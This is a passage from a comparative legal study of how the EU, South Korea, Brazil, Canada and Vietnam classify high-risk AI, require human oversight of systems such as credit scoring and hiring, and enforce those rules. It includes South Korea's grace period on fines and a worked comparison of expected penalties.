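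Brazil's text has a smaller version of the same gap, though. Its articles on governance measures and impact assessments refer to a developer or deployer that puts a system into circulation on the market, and the bank could argue that it hasn't done this. The argument would probably fail, because the bill defines that phrase as first making the system available to its users, and the loan officers are users. Even if it succeeded, applicants would keep their rights to an explanation and a human review, which don't depend on the phrase.

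All of this follows from treating AI as a product. Toys and lifts reach people through a sale, so a law about selling them protects the people who use them. But an organisation can build a scoring model and use it on a million applicants without selling it. A country that borrows this product-based approach therefore has to write its law to cover in-house use explicitly.

### Scores that staff only consult

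Kang's second doubt concerned cases where the AI produces a score and a loan officer merely consults it. Someone then has to work out how much the score affected the result before deciding whether the system is high-impact. Kang wanted a clearer standard for this.

A model's influence on human decisions would be hard to measure. Suppose loan officers depart from the model's recommendation in 12 of 1,000 cases. They may be deferring to the model without much thought, or they may be reading each file and agreeing because the model is accurate. The bank's records would look the same either way. A classification test that depends on influence therefore needs either a study of how officers work or a rule about which side to favor when the evidence is unclear.

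The EU avoids the problem for loans by treating systems that profile applicants as high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a score that only supports a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage, which is still high-risk. Brazil's text exempts an intermediate technology only if it doesn't "influence or determine" the result (*influencie ou determine*). That is a low threshold for coverage, since a score that an officer looks at before deciding has probably influenced the decision.

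The EU's Court of Justice had already faced a similar question in data protection law. In 2023 it ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. That test has the difficulty Kang described, because "strongly" is a matter of degree. The AI Act's classification rule is easier to apply to credit scoring.

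The EU classifies systems less consistently outside credit. The Commission's examples exempt software that transcribes and summarises an interview with someone applying for public benefits, as long as the official was present and can check the summary. But a summary that leaves out a disability could easily change the outcome. Here the official's presence does affect the classification, because the software's task is then treated as only procedural.

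Kang also asked whether South Korea's list covers setting insurance premiums and automated investing as well as loan screening. The words "such as" suggest that loans are only an example, but an insurer can't tell from them how far the category extends. Kang was asking for a list that lets companies predict whether a service is high-impact, not for all these services to be included.

The EU names life and health insurance and covers both risk assessment and pricing. Its draft guidelines add private long-term care insurance and some personal pensions, but exclude motor and home insurance. In Brazil, coverage would again depend on what counts as essential. Canada's proposed amendment would have covered the most types of insurance, because the "cost" of a service includes the premium on any policy, including car insurance.

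Kang reported that, because of this uncertainty, some Korean companies were considering an internal "medium-risk" group for services that could harm consumers but might not meet the legal definition of high-risk. If they do this, the unclear law will have changed how companies handle services outside its scope.

### Who hears about a "no"

All five texts let a company classify its own system first, or at least don't prohibit the company from doing so. They differ more in what happens when the company decides that its system is not high-risk.

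The EU requires the most paperwork, since even a provider that claims the exemption has to register its system and keep a written assessment. The authority can investigate and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. But the registration and assessment duties apply only to a provider that accepts that its system is on the list. A bank that believes its model only detects fraud, or only handles holiday loans, can conclude that the model is not on the list and does not need to be registered. The European Commission expects such a bank to be able to prove its case to the authority, but the authority would first have to find out about the model.

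South Korea's Act requires operators to review whether their AI is high-impact, and lets them ask the science ministry for confirmation. An operator that is confident its AI is not high-impact has no reason to ask. Canada's bill would have required companies to record their reasons for each assessment, but not to submit that record.

Brazil's text makes the initial assessment voluntary. Gomes explains that senators changed it from an obligation to good practice out of respect for economic freedom. A company that does the assessment can expect credit for it if it later faces a penalty. After hearing a company's side, the authority can order it to reclassify its system, and a company that disputes the high-risk label can petition its sector's regulator. These rules give officials plenty of power over the systems they know about but little help in finding the others.

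Brazil deliberately made its list open, unlike the EU's. Gomes argues that a fixed list would go out of date and unfairly favour companies whose risky uses were not on it. The Brazilian text requires public participation, an analysis of the regulatory impact and a hearing for the affected industries before regulators add a use. In the EU, the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas, as the amended text in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* confirms. Adding a ninth area would need new legislation. An open list is less predictable for companies and leaves regulators open to continual lobbying, but it lets them protect people the drafters didn't think of.

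Kahn-Freund's theory implied that clauses on who classifies a system as high-risk would change when a law moved between countries where power is distributed differently. That prediction is about half right here. The company makes the first decision everywhere, but a ministry can overrule it in South Korea, while in Brazil that power belongs to the authority that coordinates AI supervision, which can work with sectoral regulators. For banks, Brazil's approach is closer to the EU's than it looks, because the AI Act also relies on financial supervisors to oversee banks' high-risk systems.

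General-purpose chatbots raise a newer problem because users can put them to high-risk uses. A loan officer, for example, might paste applicants' files into one and ask for a score. The European Commission notes that under the EU Act, a bank that repurposes a general system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. Brazil's text has a similar rule. Its rapporteur rejected three amendments that would have removed changes of purpose from the rule, because a new purpose can change the risk even if the software stays the same.

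### Other people, other lists

The lists differ more on other uses than they do on loans. The table leaves out Vietnam, because the prime minister's list determines which uses are high-risk there, and it uses the amended version of Canada's bill.

| Person affected | EU | South Korea | Brazil (committee text) | Canada (as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicant whom software ranks | High-risk | High-impact | High-risk | High-impact |
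| Employee whose performance software rates | High-risk | Unclear | High-risk | Unclear |
| University student whose exam AI grades | High-risk | Not listed | High-risk if the grade is decisive for progress | Not listed |
| Patient whose scan AI reads | High-risk if the device needs outside assessment | High-impact if the effect is significant | High-risk if the danger is significant | Left to medical device law |
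| Person whom police software rates as a likely offender | Banned or high-risk, depending on the method | Unclear | Banned, but a high-risk entry overlaps | High-impact, but government bodies are exempt |

Hiring shows the most agreement. The applicant-ranking software from earlier sections is in the strict tier in all four columns. The differences begin after hiring. The EU and Brazil also cover promotion, dismissal and performance monitoring. The Future of Privacy Forum translates the Korean entry as "employment", but the Korean word, *chaeyong*, means hiring, a difference that someone comparing the laws in English could easily miss. Kang listed other personnel decisions among the open questions.

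The EU and South Korean entries on education differ in scope for no obvious reason. The EU's covers institutions "at all levels", whereas South Korea's covers early childhood, primary and secondary education. A Korean university could therefore use AI to grade final exams without falling under that entry, though a public university might fall under a separate one on decisions by public institutions.

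Predictive policing is the most political example. The EU bans software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality. If the software also uses other evidence, it is high-risk but legal. Brazil's text omits the word "solely" and bans the assessment of personality, characteristics or past behaviour to predict offending. But the next article allows authorities to use personal profiles to predict offences during an investigation, and classifies this use as high-risk. Brazil's ban looks stricter than the EU's, but police could reasonably argue that it doesn't cover a tool that rates a suspect's chance of reoffending, and a court would have to decide which article applies.

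South Korea bans no uses of AI. Its entry on policing covers biometric information in criminal investigations and arrests, which would include face recognition but not a score based on someone's criminal record. The broader entry on public decisions might cover that score. If it does, police who built the tool themselves could face the same question as the bank about whether they are "providing" AI.

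Canada's proposed list included AI that helps police officers enforce the law, but the bill exempted government. The entry would therefore have applied more readily to companies that sell software to the police than to the federal police. An article published by Mondaq calls the exemption dangerous because people can't take their business elsewhere when they dislike how their government uses AI. It also argues that part of the bill may have exceeded Ottawa's constitutional powers, so a wider version might have created new legal problems.

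Existing regulation of medical devices led the EU and Canada to opposite results. In the EU, AI in a device is high-risk because medical device law already requires an outside body to assess the device. In Canada, the minister's list covered health care but left out medical devices because they already had their own law. Canadian patients might have been just as safe under that law. In Brazil, AI is high-risk if it assists diagnosis or treatment in a way that puts the patient at significant risk, whatever the status of the device. This could include an app that no device regulator has reviewed.

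Brazil and Canada also treated social media differently. The Canadian minister's list included AI that moderates or ranks content online. Brazil's senators deleted a similar entry after objections that it was too vague and threatened free expression.

### Which differences change who is protected

"High-risk" and "high-impact" differ only in wording, and a bank or an employer would learn almost nothing from the label. The definitions of AI also matter little here, because a model that learns from past loans to predict repayment meets all of them. Brazil doesn't name credit, which is probably also just a difference in wording, but that depends on the central bank.

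The EU presumes that a listed system is high-risk and requires the provider to argue for an exception. In South Korea, an operator must conclude that its own system is on the list and has a "significant" effect before it owes the extra duties. The two tests could give the same answer for every system if companies applied them honestly, but when the answer is uncertain, the Korean test makes it easier for a company to do nothing.

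Similar terminology and definitions don't make laws compatible, according to the Mondaq article. Differences in the definitions and exemptions around the high-risk lists most clearly change who is protected. South Korea names loan screening more plainly than Brazil does, yet a Korean applicant could get less protection because of one verb in the definition of an operator. Canada's amended list included policing, but the exemption for government would have removed much of the effect of including it.

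Studies that measure the EU's influence by counting matching entries in national lists of high-risk uses can miss important differences. South Korea would score well on credit and hiring, but the score wouldn't reflect the difference that matters most to a loan applicant. A better comparison would first look at who owes the duties, then at how much influence an AI system must have on a decision to count as high-risk, and finally at the lists.

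## Comparing what human oversight requires

If a bank's credit-scoring model is high-risk, the bank needs human oversight, which can mean supervising the system or reviewing individual decisions. A supervisor watches how the model behaves across thousands of loans, notices if it starts rejecting too many self-employed people, and switches it off if necessary. A reviewer reopens a rejected application because the applicant asked. A bank can do either job without the other. A supervisor might fix the model but leave every past rejection in place, and a reviewer might reopen a hundred applications without noticing that the model made the same mistake in all of them.

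In EU law, the AI Act covers human supervision, while the GDPR gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions. A legislature that copies only the AI Act's oversight clause therefore gets the supervision without the right to intervention.

### The parts of Article 14

Most of the AI Act's oversight clause concerns design. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must build a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The provider can put the oversight measures into the software, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider must also deliver the system in a form that enables its overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

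- understand what the system can and can't do, well enough to spot malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular case not to use the system, or to override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Because the article uses the word "enabled", a provider complies by making an override possible. The article does not specify how often anyone must use the override or how long a person must spend on a case.

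For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition that picks someone out of a crowd, the deployer also may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. No other part of the article sets a number of people. But the rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a wrong match can do the most damage, if EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

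The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, keep the logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, and a bank must tell loan applicants that it is using one. Deployers are free to organise their own resources, so the bank decides how many reviewers to employ. A bank also meets the monitoring duty if it follows EU financial law on internal governance. A country that copied this provision without comparable banking rules would excuse its banks from monitoring with very little in its place.

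*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions that a recruiter can answer, such as whether more than one person oversees each case, whether overseers can adjust a ranking outside a few predefined situations, and whether their disagreements with the system are used in later updates. A company could answer no to the first and third questions and still have a decent argument that it complies. Answering no to the second is harder to defend, because Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override the system "in any particular situation".

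### What the other texts leave out

South Korea's Act reduces all this to one line, which Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, translates as a duty to "assign human management and oversight of high-impact AI". Under a science ministry guideline, operators should set standards and methods for human involvement while developing the system, then carry out regular inspections and training while it runs. The Act lets the minister publish such details and recommend that operators follow them, so the details are less binding than the duty itself.

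The bigger change is in who owes the duty. The ministry reads "AI business operator" as covering companies that develop AI or resell it. It treats a company that uses AI in its own work as a "user", which the Act protects. If a developer sells applicant-ranking software to a supermarket, the developer, not the supermarket, has to arrange human oversight, even though the supermarket's manager rejects the applicants. Park would instead have deployers assign someone to approve decisions that affect people's rights, such as hiring, and have developers be ready to step in during emergencies in systems that affect physical safety. That seems right, since a software company can't sit in on a supermarket's hiring decisions.

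The guideline also helps the bank in the dispute over in-house models, because it excludes companies that only provide the results of AI as a service. A court could still disagree with the ministry. Human involvement can also affect whether a system counts as high-impact in South Korea or, as Viet An Law notes, high-risk in Vietnam.

The *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), passed by Vietnam's National Assembly, is much broader, requiring people to keep control over "all decisions and behaviors" of AI systems, whatever their risk level. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can supervise and intervene, and deployers must keep intervention possible during use. Unlike Article 14, the law also bans anyone from obstructing, disabling or falsifying these mechanisms. Government officials keep their authority to decide and are responsible for reviewing what the AI produces.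 Nam Dương's *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?*, in the newspaper Lao Động, reproduces a later decree that calls for oversight mechanisms suited to the level of risk. Neither the law nor the decree describes the competence an overseer needs or mentions over-reliance.

The version of Brazil's bill that a senator introduced in 2023 was the closest to the EU's rules. It repeated the five abilities almost item by item, including awareness of over-reliance. It also required meaningful human involvement and a final human decision where the effects would be irreversible or could endanger life, which is stricter than anything in Article 14. The Senate's text gives affected people a separate right to human review.

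Canada's bill had no oversight clause when the government tabled it in 2022. It required companies to reduce risks and monitor whether their measures worked. In a 2023 companion document, the government said human oversight would be one of the principles behind future regulations, but it never wrote them. Park says the bill influenced South Korea's choice of the term "high-impact", but South Korea could not have borrowed an oversight rule from the bill as tabled.

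| Part of the EU duty | South Korea | Brazil (as introduced) | Canada (as tabled) | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider designs for oversight | In general terms | Yes | No | Yes |
| Overseer has competence, training and authority | Training only, in a guideline | Not in the clause | No | No |
| Overseer stays aware of over-reliance | Not in the Act | Yes | No | No |
| Overseer can override or stop the system | Not spelled out in the Act | Yes | No | Yes, as "intervention" |
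| Two people confirm a biometric match | No | No | No | No |
| Deployer has its own oversight duties | No, on the ministry's reading | Yes | Monitoring of risk measures only | Yes |

None of the four texts kept the two-person check. That matters less than it seems to, because the EU lets governments exempt many uses from it. It matters more that the requirement to give the overseer authority has largely disappeared. A loan officer can't use an override button if the manager forbids overrides, but under most of these texts the bank could still cite the button as evidence of human oversight.

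### How Brazil lost review by a person

The right to have a decision reviewed has been copied between legal systems for longer, and Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, is the best-documented case. Article 22 of the GDPR bans organisations from making decisions about a person solely by automated means if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

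Brazil reversed the starting point. Under the current text, available in English as lgpd-brazil.info's *Article 20*, a company may automate the decision, and the person can ask for a review afterwards. This is more generous than the GDPR in some ways, since it covers any solely automated decision that affects a person's interests, expressly including decisions about credit profiles. The company must explain its criteria on request, and if it refuses on grounds of commercial secrecy, the data protection authority may audit it. But the article doesn't specify who or what must do the review.

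It originally did, and the requirement disappeared in stages:

- In July 2018 Congress passed the LGPD with a right to review "by a natural person".
- In December 2018 President Michel Temer issued an executive order that created the data protection authority and also deleted those words.
- In 2019 Congress turned the order into a statute and restored the requirement as a new third paragraph. The authority would write the rules and take a company's size and volume of data into account.
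- In July 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro signed the statute but vetoed that paragraph.
- In October 2019 Congress let the veto stand. As Serpro's *Congresso aprecia veto ao artigo 20 da LGPD*, an article from the federal government's IT company, explains, another machine could now do the review.

According to *Alterações na Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados* (2019), a note in Portuguese by the law firm Mayer Brown, the government objected that human review would harm the business models of several companies, notably startups. The note adds that the government feared effects on the supply and price of consumer credit, and through them on inflation and monetary policy. It lists the economy and science ministries, the comptroller general and the central bank as the bodies behind the veto.

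This is unusually good evidence for Kahn-Freund's view that power determines which clauses transfer. Historians often have to guess who had a clause removed, but here the opponents recorded their names and reasons at the time. The rest of the article survived, including the duty to explain criteria. Culture doesn't explain the removal well, because Congress had twice voted for review by a person.

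The reasons for the veto were weaker. The right applied only to people who asked, and the vetoed paragraph already let the authority be less strict with small companies. Large lenders had a better case, because they would have had to keep staff who could reassess an automated score, but any effect of this on inflation would have been remote.

If the applicant's income was wrong in the file, a machine review using the right figure may produce a different answer. But if the file was accurate and the model was biased, the same model will reject the applicant again. Lannes finds that the law set no clear criteria for companies to put the right into practice. Furtado reports in *Insights from the ANPD's new technical note on automated decisions* that in May 2025 the authority was still summarising responses to a public consultation on the subject.

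The pending AI bill would restore human review for high-risk systems. It would also help with a gap created by the word "solely" in both the LGPD and the GDPR. If a bank's loan officer glances at each score, the bank can say that a person made the decision, and Article 20 of the LGPD then doesn't apply.

### Whether overseers catch mistakes

Both jobs assume that people notice when a machine is wrong. Doubts about this predate the AI Act. In a 2022 article, the American scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that relied on people to oversee government algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. Green wanted agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it was appropriate and that the proposed oversight worked.

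The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has since tested the question on professionals. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They first had 528 members of the public do an arithmetic task and play a game about repaying money, then trained models on the results. The professionals saw 12 pairs of applicants drawn from this group and chose which of each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

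The researchers assigned 460 professionals to work without AI, 474 to get advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 to get advice from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned the professionals who got its advice that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave each characteristic.

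The warning didn't protect the applicants. Professionals were as likely to follow the generic model, which discriminated, as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. With the fair model they no longer did, and with the generic model they discriminated against women. The generic model also pushed choices against Italians. The fair model didn't reduce nationality bias, partly because professionals overrode it to suit their own preferences.

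Yet participants often disregarded the software's advice. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard advice from a machine, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned significantly more if they had always followed the advice.

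This was an online experiment with small payments, and choosing between two short profiles differs from reading a loan file. No participant had a daily quota or a manager who disliked overrides, so we can't infer how far a tired loan officer defers to a score. But the participants did this kind of work for a living, and the researchers told them exactly what was wrong with the model. A less well-informed overseer is unlikely to do better. The European Commission (2025) drew the same conclusion, that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination.

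Other research finds different mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review, cites a 2018 study in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their old habits. It also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. The dermatologists trusted the AI too much, while the judges, like the HR staff and bankers, gave the tool's advice limited weight. Article 14 warns overseers only about trusting AI too much. A regulator that treated frequent overrides as proof of good oversight would have rated the professionals in the experiment highly.

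### Ten reviewers or half a reviewer

Suppose the bank receives 100,000 loan applications a year and a person reviews each one. At ten minutes per application, the reviews take about 16,700 hours, or ten full-time reviewers working roughly 1,670 hours a year each. At thirty seconds, they take about 830 hours, or half of one reviewer's year. These figures are invented, but ten-minute reviews take twenty times as many hours as thirty-second reviews for any number of applications.

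A reviewer with thirty seconds can read the score and perhaps the applicant's income, while one with ten minutes can also check the payment history and consider why the model counted it against the applicant. But both banks could show an inspector the same evidence: a named officer, a training certificate, a working override button and six months of logs.

A lawyer for rejected applicants would argue that thirty seconds of review isn't "effective" oversight and that half a reviewer isn't the "necessary support". These are good arguments that a court may eventually accept. The bank would reply that the Act lets it organise its own resources and that nobody has set a minimum. No court has decided the question yet, and the European standard on human oversight isn't finished.

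The half-time reviewer could instead use those 830 hours to read 5,000 files, one in twenty, for ten minutes each. If the model wrongly rejects 1,000 people, a random sample of this size would contain about 50 of them, enough to reveal a pattern if the reviewer recognises the mistakes. This is probably better supervision than a glance at every file, but it doesn't help the other 950 people unless they can ask for a review. Researchers at HIIG, a Berlin institute, argue that human judgement matters most in ambiguous cases, so the bank might choose borderline files instead of random ones. It would then miss the cases where the model gives a confident but wrong answer.

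Review on request is cheaper than it sounds. If 2,000 rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took half an hour, the bank would need 1,000 hours of work, or about three-fifths of a full-time reviewer's year. On those numbers, the Brazilian government's worry about the price of credit looks exaggerated, though costs would rise quickly if most rejected applicants asked.

An inspector needs more than paperwork to tell the two banks apart. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive measurements of whether oversight works. Both banks would pass a checklist. To measure oversight, the inspector could slip files with known errors into the officers' normal work and count how many they catch. Few new regulators will have the staff to do this often, but an inspector would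 learn more about a bank from even one such test than from its training certificates.

### Rules that give oversight content

Overriding an automated system can have consequences at work for the person who does it. In interviews after the experiment, professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. A loan officer in that position needs job protection more than a better interface. The EU's directive on platform work, which covers jobs such as food delivery through an app, protects people who oversee automated systems from dismissal or discipline for doing so. Governments had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. The AI Act requires that overseers have authority but contains no similar protection, so a country that copies only the AI Act will not copy this safeguard.

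The professionals complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A bank can't fully provide this feedback in training, because it never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. It can at least show officers past errors that came to light in other ways, such as through complaints.

Requiring written reasons helps if the rule covers both accepting and overriding a score. If an officer has to justify an override but can accept a score with one click, accepting is less work, and busy officers will do it more often. Requiring a short reason in both cases removes that incentive and gives a rejected applicant something specific to dispute.

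An appeal works best if someone other than the original loan officer hears it within a fixed time and can grant the loan. Brazil's law gives applicants a right to request a review but requires none of these conditions. The oversight duty in South Korea's AI Act gives applicants no right to appeal, so they depend on the country's credit and data protection laws.

Courts matter most in Vietnam's version. If a high-risk system causes damage, the deployer has to compensate the victim, even if the deployer followed every rule. It can recover the money from the provider only if the two agreed on that beforehand. This liability could improve oversight more than a detailed list of an overseer's abilities, because a bank that pays for its model's mistakes has a reason to hire people who can find them. But to get compensation, a rejected applicant has to discover the mistake, prove a loss and find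 a court willing to rule against a bank.

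## Whether a law in force is enforced: South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act has placed duties on companies since 22 January 2026, nearly two years before the EU's high-risk duties start. It has been in operation longer than any other national law with a risk tier like the EU's. The government has put off the fines, so the record so far consists mainly of companies' questions about what the law means.

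### Nineteen bills, one law

The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, twelve days after it impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law. The parties agreed on little else that month, but 260 members voted for the bill and one against, with three abstentions, according to *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (이, 2026). The Act merged 19 bills: five from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two sponsored jointly by members of both, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024).

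The merger helps to explain the vote, because the resulting Act appealed to members with different priorities. When the Act passed, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) described three parts: new national bodies, including a commission and a safety research institute; support for research, training data and data centres; and rules to build trust in high-impact and generative AI. A member who mainly wanted data centres could vote for the same text as one who mainly wanted safeguards. An earlier, more one-sided merged bill rested on the principle of permitting AI first and regulating it later. Civil society groups and the National Human Rights Commission opposed that principle, and the bill lapsed when the previous Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

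The Assembly amended the Act before it took effect. Shin & Kim date the amendment to 30 December 2025, with some parts in force from January 2026 and the rest from 21 July. The main July changes concern policymaking and public procurement. When it makes policy, the government must now involve people who have trouble using AI products, a group that in a draft decree included jobseekers, farmers, fishers and women who had interrupted their careers. In procurement, the ministry can now confirm which AI products public bodies should consider first. 이 (2026) points out in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, a legal column for companies, that this procedure is separate from confirming that a system is high-impact.

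A further amendment in October requires organisations that build training data with government money to share the data through a national hub, according to 이 (2026), in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*. These changes promote AI or widen access to it, and none gives a rejected loan applicant anything new.

### How far the Act is a copy

South Korea's law most resembles the EU's in its risk tier, which lists uses and attaches extra duties to them, and in its rules on telling people that they are dealing with AI. Both laws also impose safety duties for the most powerful models. South Korea's decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations in training, ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

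The Act omits other parts of the EU design, notably the bans and the conformity assessment. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양, 2025), an article on the Act and social security, describes it as a mixture of a European model that emphasises fundamental rights and an American one that emphasises industry, with somewhat more weight on industry. *통합적 접근의 명암* (김 and 오마르, 2025), a report for ITIF, the American think tank that criticised copies of the GDPR, describes the Act as the first in the world to combine strategy, industrial promotion and regulation. ITIF likes the promotional part and thinks other countries could learn from it, but objects that the high-impact rules require companies to report on their processes, which creates paperwork without making anyone more accountable.

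Calling the whole Act a copy would therefore be misleading. Legislators seem to have made the kind of informed choice that Berkowitz and colleagues associated with successful borrowing. But an informed choice can still favour the regulated companies, and Kahn-Freund would have asked who was given the power to enforce the Act.

That power went to the science ministry. Under the Act, the ministry draws up a plan every three years to promote the AI industry. It also decides disputes about high-impact status, investigates companies and fines them. An official who found a serious breach at a leading Korean AI company would be creating trouble for a company the ministry is trying to help.

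The arrangement has advantages, since the ministry employs people who understand the technology and companies have one place to go with questions. The European Commission has a similar conflict because it both funds AI development and supervises general-purpose models. But national authorities will inspect most high-risk systems in the EU, and South Korea's Act creates no comparable body outside the ministry.

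South Korea can punish large companies when a regulator has the powers and independence to do so. In August 2025 its data protection authority fined SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, about 134.8 billion won over a leak of customer data. A lack of state capacity is therefore a poor explanation for weak enforcement of the AI law. The Assembly gave the science ministry much smaller penalties to impose under that law.

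### From self-review to a fine

The applicant-ranking software is an example of how enforcement is supposed to work. Its developer sells it to the supermarket, so the developer clearly provides AI and the dispute over in-house models does not arise.

1. The developer reviews whether the software is high-impact before selling it. Article 33 makes this a duty. In *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), a guide for companies, the lawyer 이근우 of the firm Hwawoo advises them to write down their reasons even if they conclude that a system isn't high-impact, because otherwise they can't prove they reviewed it.
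2. If the developer is unsure, it can ask the ministry to confirm the software's status. It has to submit a description of the product and a summary of the training data, and the answer can take some time. A free help desk gives advice, but it doesn't decide the question.
3. If the software is high-impact, the developer takes on the duties in Article 34, including risk management, a plan for explaining results and human oversight.
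4. If the ministry suspects a breach or receives a complaint, it can open a fact-finding investigation under Article 40. It can demand documents and send officials to the developer's offices.
5. If it finds a breach, it can order the developer to stop or correct it.
6. If the developer disobeys the order, the ministry can fine it up to 30 million won, roughly US$20,000, under Article 43.

The same maximum applies to a company that doesn't tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI, and to certain foreign companies that don't appoint a representative in South Korea. Most other breaches carry no direct fine. The developer could skip risk management altogether and face no fine unless the ministry found out and issued an order, and the developer ignored it. Under the EU Act, an authority can fine the breach itself.

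Fines are on hold for now. When the Ministry of Science and ICT published its draft decree in November 2025, it promised companies help and a grace period of at least one year for fines. According to 이근우's guide, the grace period also covers fact-finding. The duties have still applied since January, because the government has suspended only the sanctions, according to the guide.

Under this promise, the ministry could begin to fine companies on 22 January 2027 at the earliest, a year after the Act took effect. The promised delay is "at least" a year, so it could last longer, and the government has given no end date.

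The ministry also hasn't finished the rules. It has published five guidelines, on transparency, safety, classification, operators' duties and impact assessment (Shin & Kim, *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업*, 2026), but has yet to issue two formal notices on how to carry out the duties. 박's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026) reports that the ministry published a draft on high-impact AI in March and another on high-performance AI in July, and that both were still pending on 29 October.

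The EU's standards were late too, but it postponed the duties themselves, while South Korea kept the duties and postponed the penalties. The Korean approach lets companies and officials learn from real cases. It may also help someone who sues for damages, because a lawyer can argue that the developer broke a duty already in force. Its drawback is that careful companies are spending money on compliance this year that careless ones are saving.

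### What 461 enquiries can show

The help desk's enquiry counts are the best numbers on how companies are responding. By late September 2026 it had received 461 online enquiries, including 212 about transparency and 117 about whether a system was high-impact, according to the trade newspaper ETNews.

| Subject | Enquiries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency duties | 212 | 46% |
| High-impact status | 117 | 25% |
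| Other | 132 | 29% |
| Total | 461 | 100% |

The total averages about 13 consultations a week over eight months, but interest was probably much greater at the start. According to a ZDNet Korea headline from the end of March, weekly consultations had fallen to a third of their earlier level. Companies may have found their answers in the guidelines, or they may have realized that nobody would fine them.

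Transparency probably draws the most questions because the duty applies to far more companies, including any that offer a product built on generative AI. Some of the questions come from the rules themselves. A company can mark AI-generated content invisibly, with data that only a machine can read, but the guideline then requires it to tell users at least once, in text or speech, that the content is AI-generated. Companies complain that this removes most of the benefit of the invisible mark.

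The enquiries about high-impact status are more relevant to whether the borrowed tier works. They show that the wording still leaves companies unsure eight months after the duties began, despite a guideline on this question. They also show that at least some companies are trying to comply, since one that intended to ignore the law would have little reason to write to the ministry that enforces it.

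The numbers don't measure whether any company changed a product, how many different companies asked, what they did with the answers, or how many decided without asking that the law didn't apply to them. The companies in that last group matter most to a job applicant, and a help desk has no record of them. A company might also ask about high-impact status in the hope of avoiding the duties.

There is a little indirect evidence of how companies have behaved. When the EU began enforcing its transparency rules in August, *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수* (이 and 남, 2026) reported a view in the industry that they would change little in South Korea, where the AI Basic Act was already in force. That could mean that Korean companies had already adapted, or equally that few of them sell much AI in Europe.

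Better evidence would be the number of formal requests for confirmation, the ministry's decisions and the changes companies made afterwards. Korean press coverage up to mid-November mentions no corrective order, no fine and no published confirmation. The grace period easily explains the absence of fines and largely explains the absence of orders, but companies have been able to request confirmation since January. If the ministry has made such decisions, other companies would learn more from even ten of them, published without company names, than from another guideline.

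South Korea has a statute, a strategy and a set of guidelines but no inspections, which resembles the mimicry Pritchett and colleagues describe. It is too early to call it mimicry, though, because the government announced the delay in inspections beforehand and has said it is temporary.

### What the threat of a fine is worth

Once the grace period ends, the size of the fine will matter. A simple way to measure its deterrent effect is

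expected penalty = chance of a sanction × size of the fine

Suppose a recruitment company with a worldwide annual turnover of 1 trillion won sells the same ranking software in South Korea and the EU. In South Korea, the maximum fine is 30 million won. For breaches of the high-risk duties, the EU Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For this company, 3% is 30 billion won, which is more than €15 million (25.5 billion won at an assumed rate of 1,700 won to the euro). The EU maximum is therefore 1,000 times the Korean one.

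Nobody knows how likely a sanction will be in either place. The percentages below are assumptions, and the table uses the maximum fine throughout.

| Assumed chance of a fine each year | Expected penalty, South Korea | Expected penalty, EU |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300,000 won | 300 million won |
| 5% | 1.5 million won | 1.5 billion won |
| 20% | 6 million won | 6 billion won |
| 100% | 30 million won | 30 billion won |

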